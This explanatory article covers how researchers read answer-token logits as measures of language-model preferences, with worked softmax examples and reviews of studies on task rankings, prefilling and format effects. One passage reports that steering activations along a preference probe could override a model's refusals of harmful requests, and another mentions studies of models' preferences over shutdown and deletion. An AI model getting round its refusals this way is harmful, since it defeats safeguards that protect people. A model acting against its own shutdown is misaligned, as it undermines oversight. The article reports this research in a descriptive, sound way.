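# Reading answer-token logits as a measure of a language model's preference, and comparing them across prompts with different numbers of options

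## The scores a model gives at the answer position

A large language model is a neural network that scores every piece of text that could come next in a passage. A separate procedure then uses these scores to pick one piece. When the passage is a question with lettered options, each letter gets a score, including the letters of answers the model does not go on to give. Researchers use these scores to measure which option the model prefers, and by how much.

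Researchers in several fields use the scores a model gives to possible answers as a measure of its preferences or opinions. Surveys of model opinion give a model questionnaires written for people and compare its answer probabilities with the distribution of human responses. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) calls this standard practice, though it notes that the models' distributions are usually much sharper than the human ones. Researchers who study moral and economic choice want to measure the strength of a choice as well as its direction, which takes many trials with a human subject. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) offered twelve models pairs of investment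 portfolios. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a network, need a quantity that responds to small internal differences. Other researchers study the preferences of AI systems themselves. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) took the probabilities of two letters as a sign of which task a model would rather do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead studied the choices models made, requiring them to perform the tasks they picked, and found stable leanings towards certain kinds of task in 20 models. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for studying such preferences. Whether a model represents things as good or bad bears on AI welfare (the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally), and preferences that change with the persona a model adopts could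 mislead safety methods that monitor its internal states.

### From a prompt to a probability

Take this prompt: "Which task would you rather do? A: write a poem. B: sort a spreadsheet."

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or numbers. The vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens a model can read or write, often 100,000 or more. A capital letter is usually a single token. Buchanan and Foster confirmed that A, B and C were each a single token in every model they tested, so one token could express a whole choice.

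At each position in a text, the model uses the tokens so far to compute a number for every token in its vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, or raw logit where "logit" alone could be ambiguous, and it can be any real number. Only the logits at the answer position, where the next token would be the answer, matter here. Buchanan and Foster fixed this position by ending their prompts with the words "I choose Option", which a letter would naturally follow.

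Suppose that at the answer position the logit of A is 21.0 and the logit of B is 19.5. Every other token also has a logit, including "The", "I", "Sorry" and a line break. We can combine these other logits into one number by raising *e* to the power of each, adding the results and taking the natural logarithm of the sum. Suppose this gives 18.0. No single token needs to have a logit of 18.0. If the rest of the vocabulary were 100,000 tokens with equal logits, each would have a logit of only about 6.5.

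The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token *i*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the example $e^{21.0}$ is about 1,319 million, $e^{19.5}$ about 294 million and $e^{18.0}$ about 66 million, for a total of 1,679 million. A therefore has a probability of 0.79, B has 0.18, and 0.04 is left for everything else. (Rounding makes these add up to 1.01. To three places they are 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039.)

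To write text, a program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Before applying the softmax, the program divides every logit by a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favors tokens with higher logits. A temperature of 1 leaves the logits unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the difference between A and B from 1.5 to 3.0, so A makes up 95% of the draws that produce either letter. A temperature of 2 halves the original difference to 0.75, and A's share is 68%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the token with the highest logit approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

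This randomness doesn't affect the scores, because they are read before a token is sampled. Wasson and colleagues point out that the same prompt therefore gives the same scores every time, so one pass through the model directly gives what an experimenter with human subjects has to estimate from repeated trials. When they got the scores through a company's interface, they kept the temperature at 1 so that the scores would describe the unscaled distribution.

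### The four quantities that papers report

The first score is the raw logit, which is 21.0 for A. The second is the probability over the whole vocabulary, which is 0.79 for A and 0.18 for B. Many papers give its logarithm instead, the log-probability, which is −0.24 for A and −1.74 for B. We can also use the whole-vocabulary probabilities to find the probability outside the options, which is the chance that the next token is neither letter, here 0.04.

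A third quantity, the renormalised option probability, leaves that remainder out. Dividing each label's probability by the total for both labels, 0.961, raises A from 0.786 to 0.818 and B from 0.175 to 0.182. Applying the softmax to the two label logits alone gives the same result, because the sum over the full vocabulary cancels in the division. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) does this with the letters A to D and describes the result as a precise measurement of the model's preference. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) uses the same calculation to study multiple-choice tests.

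Renormalising can hide how little probability a model put on the labels. A model that gave A a probability of 0.0082 and B 0.0018, and put the other 99% on words that open a refusal, would also score 0.82 and 0.18. How much this matters depends on the model. In the moral choices that Wasson and colleagues studied, the two labels together held between 0.984 and 0.9999 of the probability on average. Buchanan and Foster found nearly all of the probability on the labels for most of the models they studied, but only 0.758 for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. A renormalised figure is much easier to trust when the paper also reports the total probability on the labels.

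The fourth quantity is the logit gap, the logit of A minus the logit of B, which here is 21.0 − 19.5 = 1.5. It equals the natural logarithm of the odds of A over B. Those odds are about 4.5 whether they are calculated from the second quantity (0.786 / 0.175) or the third (0.818 / 0.182). The gap is measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A gap of zero means even odds, and a negative gap means that B is ahead.

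Logit gaps are more practical than probabilities because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. Adding one nat to the gap raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but it raises 0.01 only to 0.027, a change that would barely show on a chart. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), an interpretability study of moral judgement, had this problem in its data: the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59% of its examples. It therefore measured judgements as a difference of logarithms between a small group of words, such as "Acceptable" and "Yes", and their opposites.

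All four numbers describe the next token. Treating them as measures of preference requires a further assumption, which Wasson and colleagues explicitly acknowledge making. They read the token before the model had produced any reasoning, and they cite findings that models can reach different conclusions when they elaborate before answering. Buchanan and Foster go further and treat the gap as a scaled difference in utility, which requires conditions that the softmax does not guarantee.

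### The constant that the softmax drops

Now subtract 4 from every logit in the vocabulary. A falls to 17.0, B to 15.5, and the other tokens together to 14.0.

| Quantity | Original logits | Every logit lowered by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logits of A and B | 21.0 and 19.5 | 17.0 and 15.5 |
| Probabilities over the whole vocabulary | 0.79 and 0.18 | 0.79 and 0.18 |
| Probability outside the options | 0.04 | 0.04 |
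| Renormalised option probabilities | 0.82 and 0.18 | 0.82 and 0.18 |
| Logit gap | 1.5 nats | 1.5 nats |

Only the raw logits move. The subtraction multiplies every term in the softmax by $e^{-4}$, above and below the line, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_i-4}}{\sum_j e^{z_j-4}} = \frac{e^{-4}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{-4}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Conversely, two sets of logits that give the same probabilities can differ only by a constant added to every logit. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) contains a short proof: equal probabilities mean equal ratios between any two tokens' probabilities, and therefore equal differences between their logits. The constant may be different for each prompt, so the model may be equally likely to answer A in two prompts even if A has a logit of 21.0 in one and 17.0 in the other.

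Raw logits can carry some information across prompts. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested whether the score of a model's chosen answer could separate its right answers from its wrong ones over thousands of different questions. On a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation, the raw logit reached 72.6% for Llama 3 70B and the probability 81.7%. The probability did better in ten of the twelve models for which they had both. The level of the logits can therefore be related to something of interest, but that has to be shown by experiment, and in this one keeping the level mostly made the separation worse.

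Anyone who runs an open model can record its raw logits, but companies that sell access through a programming interface typically return log-probabilities, which are the logits minus a constant (21.24 in the example). Subtracting the constant doesn't change the gap between two options, so −0.24 minus −1.74 is still 1.5. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out more generally that subtracting the average over the vocabulary from the log-probabilities gives exactly the same numbers as subtracting it from the logits. Someone who has only the log-probabilities can therefore compute all of the four quantities except the raw logit.

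In practice, the returned list of tokens is short. Wasson and colleagues received the five most probable tokens from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, eight from Grok and twenty from Gemini. They left out Anthropic's Claude because it doesn't provide token probabilities. The alternative is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models respond to moral arguments, drew 20 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used log-probabilities for its other models. Counting is much less precise. If the true probability is 0.82, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of about 0.09.

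### Other meanings of "logit"

In statistics, the logit of a probability *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. In machine learning, a logit is a score that goes into the softmax. The two are related and easy to confuse. The poem's raw logit is 21.0, while the statistical logit is 1.30 for its whole-vocabulary probability and 1.50 for its renormalised probability. The last figure matches the gap between the two raw logits only because there are two options. With more options, *p* / (1 − *p*) compares the poem with all the others combined.

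*Forbidden Facts* (2023), an interpretability paper on Llama 2, includes a theorem that uses both senses of "logit". Adding a number *c* to one token's entry in the vector of logits raises the logit of that token's probability by exactly *c*. If A's entry rises from 21.0 to 22.0 and the others stay the same, the logit of its probability rises from 1.30 to 2.30. Economists use the word in a third way, in "multinomial logit", their name for a model of choice with the same formula as the softmax. Some authors also say "logit" when their data are log-probabilities. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the name for a method that mostly ran on log-probabilities, and correctly explains that the constant separating the two drops out of its formula. This loose usage doesn't affect differences within a prompt, but it matters when a paper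 reports a single value, because the same answer to the same question can appear as 21.0, −0.24 or 1.30.

### A second prompt with more options

Suppose a second prompt offers the poem, the spreadsheet and three other tasks, and the poem's renormalised probability is 0.60, compared with 0.82 in the two-option prompt. Although both figures are on a scale from 0 to 1, the poem's probability could have fallen without the model liking it any less, because five labels now share a total that two shared before. The model may also score the poem differently against the spreadsheet when the prompt lists other tasks.

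Song and Park ran 1,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, with the original five options and again with one wrong option removed. These questions have right answers, so they don't test preference, but the answer probabilities are read the same way. The average probability of the top answer was 0.945 with four options and 0.873 with five for Llama-3 8B, 0.980 and 0.974 for Gemma-2 9B, and 0.988 and 0.985 for Qwen-2.5 7B. The extra option lowered the average by about seven percentage points for Llama and by less than one for the other two models, so no fixed correction would fit all three.

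## When a logit gap can be read as a preference

In the example prompt, the logit for the poem's label was 1.5 nats higher than the logit for the spreadsheet's. Reading that gap as a preference relies on the mathematical equivalence between sampling from a softmax and a standard economic model of choice, and on two assumptions. The first is that a label's logit rises in step with the utility of its option, where utility is an economist's number for how much a chooser values something. The second is that one unit of utility changes the logits by the same amount in every prompt.

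### Sampling as a noisy choice

Suppose a program skips the softmax. It adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the largest total. If the random numbers are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long tail to the right, the program picks each token exactly as often as the softmax would. Buchanan and Foster write the totals as

$$U_i = z_i + \tau\,\varepsilon_i$$

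where $z_i$ is the logit of token *i*, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\varepsilon_i$ is the Gumbel draw.

The proof is short. Set the temperature to 1 and turn each total into a waiting time, $T_i = e^{-(z_i + \varepsilon_i)}$, so that the largest total has the shortest wait. A Gumbel draw falls below *x* with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. The chance that token *i* takes longer than *t* is therefore

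$$P(T_i > t) = P(\varepsilon_i < -\ln t - z_i) = \exp(-t\,e^{z_i})$$

This is the waiting time of an alarm that goes off at random, at an average rate of $e^{z_i}$. When such alarms run independently, the chance that a given one goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula. The same argument holds at other temperatures, with $z_i/\tau$ in place of $z_i$.

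In the example, the logit for the poem's letter is 1.5 higher than the logit for the spreadsheet's letter, and the difference between two Gumbel draws has a standard deviation of about 1.8. This noise is large enough that, when one of the two letters is sampled, it is the spreadsheet's 18% of the time.

Economists call this model the conditional logit, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. It splits a person's utility for an option into a systematic part, which depends on the option's features, and a random part. Economists see only what people choose, so they have to assume a distribution for the random part and estimate the systematic part from many choices. With an open language model, they can read the systematic part directly because it is the logits, and the random part comes entirely from the sampler.

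The formula that describes the next token as a noisy choice based on utility applies to any prompt, whether or not the prompt is about preferences. After "The capital of France is", the logit of "Paris" is higher than the logit of "Lyon", so "Paris" has the higher utility under the formula, but this is no reason to conclude that the model likes Paris better. Buchanan and Foster therefore test separately for the consistency that economists require of a preference.

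### From logits to utilities

Their link between the two is an equation with two unknowns besides the utility itself:

$$z_i(x) = \kappa\,V_i(x) + \zeta(x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt and $V_i$ is the utility of option *i*. The scale factor $\kappa$ is the number of logit units that correspond to one unit of utility, and it must be positive. The last term, $\zeta(x)$, is the prompt's own constant, the one that the softmax drops, and it cancels from the gap between two options:

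$$z_A(x) - z_B(x) = \kappa\,[V_A(x) - V_B(x)]$$

Raw logits from different prompts therefore can't be compared as utilities. Only the gaps between logits within a prompt are identified, in the economist's sense that the data could in principle determine them.

A logit gap is the utility difference between two options multiplied by a scale, $\kappa$. Suppose the poem's utility exceeds the spreadsheet's by 1.5 units. With a $\kappa$ of 1, the gap is 1.5 nats and the poem's share of the two letters is 82%. With a $\kappa$ of 2, the gap is 3.0 nats and the share is 95%. A researcher who sees 1.5 nats in one prompt and 3.0 in another can't tell whether the utility difference doubled or the scale did. Buchanan and Foster assume that $\kappa$ is the same in every prompt. The equation also lets the utilities change with the prompt, so comparing gaps across prompts requires the utilities to stay constant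 too. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, the order of the options was more stable than the size of the gaps.

Their experiment had a natural unit of utility, which most preference studies lack. A portfolio's utility in their model is its expected return minus a penalty for risk, so utility can be measured in units of return, and $\kappa$ is the number of nats per unit of return. They calculate the risk penalty from a ratio of two slopes, in which a constant $\kappa$ cancels. Poems and spreadsheets have no such unit, so for them we can report only the gap in nats.

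A more basic difficulty is that the logits belong to the option labels rather than to the options. If a model favors the letter A by 1.5 nats regardless of which option it labels, that bias raises only A's logit, so it does not cancel in the gap and could account for the poem's entire lead.

### Four meanings of "the model prefers the poem"

People use this sentence for claims of very different strength.

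| What the sentence may claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The poem's label is the likelier next token | One reading of the logits in one prompt |
| The model chooses the poem under any label and in any order | Readings of the same pair with the labels and the order changed |
| The poem has a place in one stable ranking of many items | Choices over many pairs, some of them held back to test the ranking |
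| The poem's higher value guides other behaviour | An experiment on something other than the choice that produced the ranking |

Each claim can be true while the ones below it are false. If a model always answers A, the poem's label is the likelier token when the poem is option A but not when it is option B. A model might choose the poem over the spreadsheet and the spreadsheet over an essay, in both orders, but also choose the essay over the poem, so that no ranking fits all three choices.

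*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, has a good example of a ranking built from logits. The researchers wrote 64 activities for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in eight groups, ranging from helpful and engaging to aversive and unsafe. They asked whether the model would prefer (A) one activity or (B) another, and started its reply with an opening bracket so that the next token would naturally be a letter. They counted the activity whose letter had the higher logit as the preferred one. They ran every pair of activities in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons (64 × 63).

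They then converted the wins into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" 1374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" 583. Because they recorded only which letter won, a lead of 0.1 nats counted as much as a lead of 10. The scores therefore summarise how consistently an activity beat the others and can't be converted back into logit gaps.

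The researchers had already found patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to emotion concepts. The "blissful" pattern was stronger on activities with high Elo scores (a correlation of 0.71), and the "hostile" pattern was stronger on those with low scores (−0.74). To test for a causal link, they added a pattern while the model read half of the activities, but not the other half. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the treated activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 emotions they tried, these effects correlated at 0.85 with the original correlations. So the ranking depends on something in the model that also represents emotion, and a habit of favoring one letter couldn't produce that. The researchers still measured a choice between A and B, though, and they call it a self-reported preference.

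Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested rankings more strictly, by using them to predict unseen choices. They gave seven models pairs of outcomes from four domains: saving people of various religions, saving animals of various species, saving people of various countries, and enacting political policies. Following a method that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, they fitted a utility to every outcome from the models' written choices. The method assumes normal noise, whereas the conditional logit assumes Gumbel noise. Across the 28 fits, one for each model and domain, the utilities correctly predicted the model's choice on an average of 94.4% of the 5% of pairs held out, and on 88.9% in the worst fit. Saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

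That is strong evidence by the standard in the table's third row. The rankings are partly as expected, with humans above elephants and elephants above cockroaches. But *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the same study, explains that the models also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims above Christians. Whether such rankings influence what the models do outside choice questions is a practical question.

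### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

Pricing options is among the behaviours closest to choosing between them. If a model's choices come from a stable utility, it should also assign a higher price to the option it chooses.

A preregistered experiment tested this with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It mainly used 28 pairs of gambles, each with a safer gamble that would probably pay a modest sum and a riskier one that would occasionally pay a large sum. For example, an 80% chance of $350 and a 20% chance of $1,400 are both worth $280 on average. In separate calls, with no memory between them, the models gave their preferred gamble and a selling price for each one.

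Let *c* be the share of calls in which a model chose the safer gamble, and *q* the chance that it priced the safer gamble higher. The chance that a random choice and a random pair of prices disagree is

$$c\,(1-q) + (1-c)\,q$$

With *c* = 0.80 and *q* = 0.35, the disagreement rate is 0.59. Some of that could be noise, since two flips of a fair coin also disagree half the time. However the answers are paired, the disagreement rate can't fall below the difference between *c* and *q*, which is 0.45 here.

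With reasoning at its lowest setting, the models' choices conflicted with their prices 48.4% of the time, and 34.2 percentage points of that were unavoidable in this sense. At the highest setting, they conflicted 30.7% of the time, and 27.1 points of that were unavoidable. In most of the conflicts, the models chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. They rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was plainly better, so they could evidently compare gambles.

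Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found the same reversal in people in 1971. The models' reversal means that the sign of a gap from a choice prompt may be wrong for a pricing prompt about the same two options. It doesn't show that models have no preferences, and it would be odd to draw that conclusion about people. The write-up of the model experiment is preliminary and doesn't establish whether the models weigh the options differently in the two tasks or have just learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversal.

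### Offering the models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman used a task further removed from the choice question. They told each model that it was entering a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. The model wrote an essay, the abstract of a grant proposal, a report on a technical incident or a translation from Chinese. Three other models, which were not told what the sponsor had offered, then compared the two texts in both orders and chose the better one by majority vote.

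There were 75 comparisons for every combination of model, task and domain, or 8,400 in all. More than half ended in a tie. In the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won about as often as a coin would come up heads. The researchers used the same tasks and judges to test other changes to the prompt:

| Difference between the two prompts | Side whose wins are counted | Share of wins | 95% interval |
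|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort or no plea | Plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

They also checked each of the 28 combinations of model and task separately. The plea for effort clearly improved the writing in 25 of them, the "world-class" role in 10, and a preferred outcome in none. The plea also made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two words.

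The evidence doesn't support the obvious objections. The preferred side did not win reliably more often when the difference in utility was larger, which counts against the idea that the outcomes were ranked too close together. The models also had room to improve, since the plea for effort easily beat a prompt that the preferred outcomes could not (48.6% of wins). Turning on reasoning for the essay task made no difference, which suggests that the models didn't simply need time to think about what was at stake.

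Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences "do not serve as behavioral incentives." Their data support a slightly weaker claim, because the interval includes win rates up to 53.6% and they didn't test the most advanced models. The results for harmful outcomes show that the sentence about the sponsor could affect the writing, but the researchers chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained the models to avoid them. Such training could make a model write worse for a harmful cause even if it doesn't generally work harder for outcomes it ranks highly.

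Essay quality may also be the wrong measure of whether a preference affects behavior. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but that results for task performance were mixed or null. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured persistence instead. The experimenters told models to send money to a recipient through a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. Every model made more attempts for some recipients than for others, and the number of attempts correlated with how much the model said it liked a donation to that recipient.

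Choices in games fit the ratings less well. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models put on a partner's payoff and on the environment, first from standard one-off questions and then from their moves in strategic games. Both weights were higher when estimated from the questions. The difference was substantial for the environment, on which every model had scored high when asked directly.

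On this evidence, a ranking from forced choices helps somewhat to predict what a model will recommend, refuse or keep trying to do. It predicts poorly how well the model will write, and it may overstate how generously the model will play. Anyone using a logit gap to predict a particular behaviour has to test that behaviour.

### Values, role-play or artefacts

Researchers who treat these readings as preferences usually start from a modest definition. *AI Revealed Preferences* defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which sets aside whether a model feels anything. On that definition, the case is fairly good. Across the study's 20 models, more capable ones had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. The paper also argues that training objectives don't easily explain the results, since developers reward models for doing tedious work and the models still avoid it.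 *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asks models which of two attributes they would rather have, for every possible pair, and goes further by presenting the answers as the kind of evidence that assessments of AI welfare call for.

Evidence from inside the model also supports reading a logit gap as a preference. Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a model's task rankings from its activations. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the rankings at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. In Gemma, they then shifted the activations for one task up along the probe's direction and the activations for the other task down. This moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to about 0.99 over the range they tried, while a random direction had no effect. Shifting activations along the probe's direction could also override the model's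 refusals of harmful requests, so what the direction encodes affects behavior outside the choice format.

The first reply is that these preferences belong to a character. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's novel, and stress that their results don't imply any subjective experience. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma an evil persona and found that its rankings no longer resembled the Assistant's (a correlation of −0.15). The internal direction changed with the persona, scoring harmful tasks below harmless ones for the Assistant and above them for the evil character. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the personas.

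This matters little for predicting what a deployed assistant will choose, because the Assistant is the character that will be choosing. It matters much more for welfare, because satisfying a preference is a benefit only if someone holds that preference, and we can't tell from a logit gap of 1.5 nats whether anyone does.

Another reply is that the model is predicting what people would say. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They showed GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories, asked which life they would prefer for themselves, and used the model's choices to learn about human preferences. In their view, the model's answers are informative because it learned from so much human writing. This could also explain the dislike of tedium in *AI Revealed Preferences*, since people often complain about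 tedious work. But a disposition that a model has copied from people can still guide what it does, and only experiments like those with the sponsor and the failing payment tool test whether it does.

The last reply, that the preference may be partly a product of the question's format, is the most awkward for anyone reading logits. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) offered models trade-offs that involved shutdown, deletion and reduced computing power, varied their severity, and found that coherent preferences were rare. This is hard to reconcile with the orderly rankings above, but the studies used different outcomes, models and formats. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, therefore kept the outcomes and models the same and changed only the format. He asked about 15 outcomes that bear on a model's own situation, using five formats that included a forced choice, a request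 for an exchange rate and a question about what the model would choose.

Hung then split up the variation that distinguishes one model's ranking from another's. Only 12.4% was common to all formats, and the other 87.6% depended on the combination of model, format and outcome. When he ran the same analysis on artificial data with no format effect, that second share stayed below 36.5% in 95% of cases. He estimated that a study would need about 38 formats to measure a model's ranking reliably.

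Hung produced these figures independently during a short research sprint, and three of his eight models gave too few usable answers to stay in the main analysis. The 87.6% covers only differences between models, so if every model put shutdown last in every format, that agreement wouldn't count in either share. Questions about shutdown or memory loss may also trigger trained responses that a choice between a poem and a spreadsheet would not.

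A smaller experiment had GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between tasks from a set of 12, some everyday and some harmful. The models answered either in free text or in a structured format that forced them to pick one. Each task's rating relative to doing nothing had the same sign in both formats, but some ratings differed by more than chance would explain. In free text, the models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, and the structured format turned those refusals into choices.

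## Getting the model to answer where the score is read

A chat model asked to choose between (A) writing a poem and (B) sorting a spreadsheet may well begin its reply with "Sure" or "I'd". The letters A and B still have logits at that point, but the gap between them compares two replies that the model is unlikely to write. Anyone who reads logits therefore has to set up the prompt so that the next token is the answer, and then check whether it is.

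### Setting up the prompt

*System1-Arena* (2026) describes a typical procedure for open models. A system message tells the model to reply with only the label of its answer. A user message gives the question, lists the options by letter and asks again for one label. The researchers put both messages into the model's chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's reply. After one pass through the network, the researchers read the scores of A, B, C and D.

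Base models have had no training in conversation, so they need a different setup. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) measured how evenly models choose when asked for a random number. It gave the base models two worked examples and then a line beginning "A:", so that a number would naturally come next.

For chat models, many researchers also prefill the reply, which means they write its first words themselves. They add something like "I choose Option", which Buchanan and Foster used, after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues as if it had written those words.

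The last step is to check the total probability on tokens outside the options, which was 0.04 in the poem example. If it is large, the model was probably about to write something other than one of the options.

### When the reply starts with something else

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two failures, misalignment and misinterpretation. In misalignment, the most probable first token is not a label, as when the reply begins "I believe the answer is A". In misinterpretation, the token is a label but the model is using it as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C". Misinterpretation is harder to detect because it puts probability on a label, so the score of A can be too high even when little probability falls outside the options.

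They tested prefilling on eight open chat models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 multiple-choice tests. In every condition, they took the label with the highest score as the model's answer. They compared the plain prompt with one that also told the model to answer only with a listed option, and with one that prefilled the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". They also recorded how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was a label. These are some of the results on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge with four options per question:

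| Model | Top token is a label, plain prompt | Top token is a label, prefilled | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 99.2% | 33.9% | 72.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 37.1% | 55.3% | 62.1% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Gemma always started its replies with "The", and its ranking of the four answer letters at that position was not much better than guessing, although it could evidently answer many of the questions. Llama's top token was an answer letter on fewer than one question in ten, but its ranking of the letters was still fairly accurate. So a reading from the wrong position may be nearly as good as one from the right position, or nearly worthless, and the letters' scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

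Prefilling raised average accuracy across the 14 tests by between 1.8 points (Ministral) and 25.9 points (Gemma-2-9B). The extra instruction was less dependable, raising Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MMLU to 70.2% but lowering Mistral-Nemo's from 65.1% to 58.1%. Ten wordings of the prefilled text mostly gave similar accuracy. Prefilling didn't always help the model start with a label. On a test of social reasoning, it reduced the share of questions on which Ministral's top token was a label from 94.3% to 71.5%.

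These tests have answer keys, so an improvement in accuracy shows that prefilling gives a better measure of the model's knowledge. A preference question about poems and spreadsheets has no key, so the closest substitute is to let the model write a full reply and check whether it gives the same option.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the label with the highest first-token score to the choice in the written reply, using six chat models and 414 survey questions about public issues. They asked each question with its options in ten orders and trained a classifier to identify the choice in each reply. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explained much, but not all, of the disagreement.

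Telling the models more strictly to start the answer with a single letter reduced the disagreement for five of the six. Showing the model an example of the format worked less well. When the example ended with "Answer: C", the larger Llama's highest-scoring letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strict instruction. Its written choices were spread more evenly. Examples are a particular problem in preference studies because no example answer to a preference question is neutral.

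In a follow-up paper, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found disagreement on 56.8% of MMLU questions for Gemma 7B, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. Gemma usually began its response with "Answer:", and Llama 2 always began with a space. Reading a later token instead made the scores only slightly more robust.

Those models are now old, and their disagreement rates may not hold for current ones, but newer models also have strong habits about how they begin a reply. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the chat version of Gemma4-31B put nearly all its probability on one opening token when solving school mathematics problems. Forcing it to start with any of the next most probable tokens hardly changed how often it got the answer right. Its opening word was therefore mostly a matter of style, and a low score for "A" at the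 start of a reply may be unrelated to the model's preference for option A.

When models chose a number from 1 to 30 in Ansari's experiment, the total probability of a valid answer ranged from 0.211 to almost 1 across the chat models and prompt formats in the main analysis. Ansari had to exclude the combination of Mistral-7B-Instruct and the prefilled text "Answer: ", where the total was below 0.0001. The check is therefore needed after prefilling as well as before it.

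### Answering a different question

Sometimes a model answers immediately but answers the wrong question. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. They then asked how many readers out of a hundred would get it right, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as answers. On 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was one of the four letters. In one example, the letter A had a probability of about 1, and the five numbers together had a probability of about 5 in a trillion. The model's full reply was "A" followed by "50" on a new line.

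Renormalising the scores of the five numbers still gave a forecast for every question. Across three Qwen3 models, those forecasts were no better than chance at separating the questions a reader answered correctly from the ones it got wrong (an average of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Prefilling the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average to 0.62. It also raised the median probability on the permitted answers from below one half to above it in all nine models checked.

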